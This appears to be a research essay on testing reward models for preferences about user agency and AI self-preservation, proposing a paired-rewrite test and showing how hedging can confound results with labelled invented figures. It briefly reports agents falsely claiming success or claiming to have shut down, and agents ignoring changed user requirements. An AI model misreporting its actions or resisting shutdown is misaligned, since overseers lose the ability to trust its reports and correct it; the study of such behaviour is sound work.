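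A test also measures control incompletely if it only checks whether a reply leaves the last step to the user. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) points out that someone who makes the final decision about whether to use an AI-written text may still lack control over the action it carries out. A test of a single reply can't show whether the user could have changed direction earlier in the conversation.

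### No agreed right answer

Researchers need a standard to call a preference a bias, and there is no agreed standard for when an assistant should defer, ask a question or decide. Researchers who want to find clear errors therefore have a reason to study other preferences.

The reason is documented for one benchmark, RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues adapted its safety questions from an existing dataset, CoCoNot, but left out subjective matters, underspecified queries and requests that treat the assistant as human, among others, because researchers still debate how models should respond to them. Underspecified queries could have tested whether a reward model favours clarifying questions, and requests that treat the assistant as human could have tested whether it favours responses that maintain social boundaries. HumanAgencyBench tests both behaviours.

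People were divided over autonomy in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026). When they chose between responses to various scenarios, they picked the option that favoured autonomy 54% of the time when the stakes were low and 46% when they were high. Versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 never picked it in about 80 trials each at either level. Choosing an option is different from judging a reply, but the gap between people and models suggests that a language model shouldn't be the only judge of agency.

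Human votes may not measure effects on agency either. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that AI systems can change what people want, so a system that satisfies their present intentions can still reduce their control over the future. They conclude that developers should evaluate long-term agency separately from user satisfaction. On this view, a reply could reduce someone's agency even if every labeller preferred it.

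Researchers can measure a preference without calling it a bias, since calculating bias strength requires only the reward model's scores. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) did something similar for refusals, where the best response is also debatable. It used five open reward models to score five ways of responding to a query under three conditions, and compared the models' preferences with users' perceptions.

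The lack of a standard therefore explains the gap in automated searches better than the gap in direct tests. The search by Wang and colleagues depends on a judge's disapproval, so it would probably miss a preference about who makes the decision if the judge did not disapprove of it.

### What the preference data contain

Preference datasets may contain few pairs in which one response supports agency more than the other. If so, researchers who start from the data would have little reason to test whether the reward model has learned to score agency-supporting responses higher, and might assume that it has not.

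The features that Movva and colleagues extracted from preference datasets provide a partial check. The table shows the features closest to human agency and the change in win rate for each, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Share of pairs | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | 24% | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | 23% | −14 |
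| Community Alignment | Says the answer depends on the user's preferences and circumstances | 12% | +1 (not significant) |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | 12% | +8 |

These differences are fairly common, which suggests that the data contain something relevant, but they are only loosely related to agency. For example, a clarifying question about a recipe has little to do with who makes a major life decision. The second feature in the table also combines expressing doubt with declining to answer, so we can't tell from its negative effect whether people object to uncertainty or to having a decision handed back to them.

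The datasets also differ. HH-RLHF annotators favoured direct advice, while Community Alignment annotators showed no clear preference between definitive recommendations and answers that depend on the user. Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may cancel out when developers mix datasets. A reward model trained on such a mixture might have only a weak average preference about leaving decisions to users, even if each dataset contained a clear one.

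The case for a shortage of examples is stronger for AI power-seeking and self-preservation. None of the features that Movva and colleagues highlight concerns an AI system's shutdown, replacement or power. But their method describes each dataset with only 32 features, so it could easily miss a rare topic.

None of RewardBench 2's six domains scores a response on whether it supports the user's agency or accepts human control of an AI system. Some of its prompts may still come from users facing important decisions, since about 70% are real messages to AI models.

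A reward model may have a preference even when its training data contain few relevant pairs. Reward models inherit some values from their base models, and Malik and colleagues found another preference that the labels can't fully explain. When they had reward models rank eight language models' responses to 977 prompts, the reward models tended to rank text from their own base model, or a close relative of it, higher than other reward models did. The preference data affected the result, but the tendency appeared with every dataset they compared. If preference data contain little about shutdown, the base model may have more influence over how a reward model scores replies about shutdown, which is a reason to run the test.

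### Closed reward models and agents trained to finish tasks

Outside researchers can rarely query the reward models behind commercial assistants, but they can talk to the assistants, so testing agency on finished models is natural. Zhang and colleagues tested finished models for self-preservation and left diagnosing its origins to future work. Anthropic could test its own preference model for disempowerment because it had access to that model.

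The training signal for agents that use tools may also have little to do with conversational preferences. A developer can reward an agent for completing a task, such as booking a flight. If nobody labels whether the agent asked permission or kept access it no longer needed, there may be no explicit preference about agency to examine.

Current benchmarks of reward models for such agents mostly measure whether the agent did the task properly. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,019 trajectories from agents working on websites, phones and desktop computers. Each trajectory is a complete record of the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Human annotators labelled each one a success or a failure, and about 43% were successes. They also graded the successful runs on efficiency and on how closely the actions matched the intent of the task, and sorted the causes of failure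 into errors of reasoning and planning, action, perception and memory. An annotator might mark an agent down under "intent" for exceeding its authority, but there is no separate label for this.

The results also show that models acting as judges often accepted runs in which the agent announced success but had failed. On the 284 hardest trajectories, the best of 27 judges scored below 70%, and the average was 52%. Zhang and colleagues found that agents sometimes falsely claim to have carried out a decision about themselves. In a test of self-preservation, a reward model that relies too much on an agent's own account could therefore reward the agent for falsely claiming to have shut down.

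*SeekJudge* (2026) presents a reward model for training computer-use agents. Agents trained with it succeeded on test tasks at least as often as agents trained with hand-written rules. The paper also presents a benchmark, CUAStepBench, which has human verdicts on whole trajectories and labels for individual steps. *ToolRM* (2025) trains a reward model on records of tool use that rule-based programs have labelled.

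*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers more than task success. Its benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, pairs a better trajectory with a worse one in four families: refusing unsafe requests, recognising when tools are irrelevant or unavailable, planning, and recovering from errors. In some of the worse planning trajectories, the agent follows an old plan after the user has changed the requirements. This comes close to testing whether an agent respects the user's control, but no family tests whether it accepts shutdown or avoids gaining unnecessary access.

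A reward for finishing could also discourage an assistant from giving someone time to decide. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) illustrates this with simulated users who have a choice to make. An assistant earns no reward if the user hasn't chosen by the end. Across 19 models, those with higher rewards tended to meet the users' other needs less well (rank correlation −0.63). This came largely from one need, which assistants often met by holding off on the choice. Without that need, the correlation weakened to −0.27 and was no longer statistically significant. Meeting the need lowered the reward because it delayed the choice; the choices themselves were no worse. With only 19 models, the estimate is rough.

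Anyone can download and query open reward models, so closed access can't explain why so few people have tested them. Researchers could also adapt existing methods to agents. Wang, Hu and colleagues made some of their worse trajectories by changing only the assistant's text and keeping the recorded tool calls. The same technique could produce two records of an agent deleting files that differ only in whether the agent first explains that the deletion is permanent. To make a pair in which only one agent waits for permission, researchers would also have to change the actions.

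Of the four explanations, closed access and training on task success seem to account best for the lack of tests on AI power-seeking and self-preservation. The lack of an agreed standard seems to matter more in explaining the lack of tests on human agency. None of the four prevents a researcher from testing an open reward model for one well-defined preference.

### A test of who makes the decision

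To test whether a reward model favours replies that leave an important decision to the user, a researcher needs a definition of that attribute that people can apply consistently. For example, a reply could count as leaving the decision to the user if it gives relevant information and considerations but doesn't recommend an option. The opposite version would give the same information and recommend one.

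The test could run as follows:

1. **Write the prompts.** Each describes an important choice between two reasonable options, such as keeping a job or taking one in another city. In half of them the user asks the assistant to decide, and in the other half she asks for help thinking it through. This matters because a reward model may score a recommendation highly simply because the user requested one. A separate set covers trivial choices, such as which film to watch.
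2. **Collect the replies.** Several assistants with different base models answer the prompts, so that a reward model's preference for its own base model's text doesn't dominate the result.
3. **Rewrite twice.** The researcher uses double rewriting to produce both versions of each reply. The rewriter makes a recommending version for each option, in case one option is simply worse advice. Rewriters from three companies each do the whole procedure.
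4. **Check the pairs.** People who can't see the scores check who makes the decision in each version, and whether the information, warmth and certainty are the same. The researcher discards pairs that fail before looking at any scores.
5. **Score the pairs.** For each prompt, the researcher subtracts the average score of the recommending versions from that of the versions that leave the choice open.

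The bias strength B is the average of these differences. With n prompts, its approximate 95% confidence interval is

B ± 1.96 · s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences. Averaging within each prompt first is important because several rewrites of replies to the same prompt are not independent evidence. Counting each one separately would make the interval too narrow.

The test must also control for length. Suppose the versions that leave the choice open are 20 words longer on average, and the reward model adds 0.01 points per word. Length alone would then produce a score difference of 0.20. The rewriter should keep the two versions within about 5% of each other in length. The researcher can then fit a line relating the remaining differences in score to the differences in length, and use it to estimate the score difference at equal length.

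### How hedging can pass for an agency effect

Hedging is harder to separate from agency because the two often occur together. An assistant that leaves a decision to the user may also write "it's hard to say" or "I'm not sure". But uncertainty about the facts is different from a view about who should decide. "The new job pays £6,000 more, and the choice is yours" leaves the decision to the user without expressing any doubt. "I'm not sure, but I think you should take it" expresses doubt and still makes a recommendation.

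To separate them, the researcher can add the same hedge, such as "I'm not entirely sure about this", at the same place in both versions. Adding the hedge takes no rewriter and gives four versions of each reply. The table shows invented average scores for 200 prompts, relative to the plain recommendation.

| | Plain | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends an option | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| Leaves the choice to the user | +0.10 | −0.50 |

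Leaving the choice to the user raises the score by 0.10 in both columns, and hedging lowers it by 0.60 in both rows. This reward model therefore gives a small reward for leaving decisions to users and a large penalty for hedging.

Suppose the researcher had not controlled for hedging, and the rewriter had added a hedge whenever it removed a recommendation. The researcher would then compare a plain recommendation (0.00) with a hedged reply that leaves the choice open (−0.50), and would conclude that the reward model penalises support for human agency, when the true effect is small and positive. If the rewriter added hedges to only half of those replies, the estimate would still be negative, at 0.10 − 0.5 × 0.60 = −0.20.

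Double rewriting would not remove this error, because the side effect depends on the direction of the rewrite. A larger sample wouldn't help either. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.9, the 95% interval for the uncontrolled estimate is already narrow, from −0.62 to −0.38, but the estimate mostly reflects the side effect.

With 200 prompts, the controlled estimate of 0.10 has an interval from −0.02 to 0.22, which would not establish that the preference exists. The researcher would need about 635 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.10. Whether such a small effect matters depends on how much scores normally vary between replies to the same prompt. Dividing the effect by that spread also lets the researcher compare reward models that use different scales.

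Two further comparisons would help to interpret the result. The first adds "but it's your decision" to a reply that still recommends an option. If this raises the score as much as removing the recommendation does, the reward model may be responding to the phrase. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found a similar fault in their grader. The second comparison uses the trivial choices. If the reward model favours leaving even the choice of film to the user, it has a general preference for open-ended replies, not one that depends on how much the decision matters.

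### Checking the result with ordinary replies

Rewritten pairs measure the effect of the attribute alone. A best-of-N check shows what happens when the reward model selects from assistants' unedited replies, where leaving a decision open and hedging may occur together.

In the invented example, suppose 40% of an assistant's ordinary replies leave the choice to the user. Of those, 60% contain a hedge, compared with 10% of the replies that recommend an option. The effects on the score are the same as in the table, and everything else about the replies adds variation that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

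Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 replies would then reduce the share that leave the choice to the user from 40% to about 34%. But among replies without a hedge, that share would rise from 23% to about 26%. The reward model slightly rewards leaving the choice to the user, but it penalises the hedges that usually come with such replies, so selecting with it makes the assistant leave the choice to the user less often.

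A developer who saw only the overall fall might add training pairs that reward replies for leaving decisions open. The four-way comparison suggests that reducing the penalty for hedging would be a more direct remedy. The researcher should therefore record hedging and length in the selected replies, as well as who makes the decision. They should also repeat the check with a second assistant, because it may hedge at different times.
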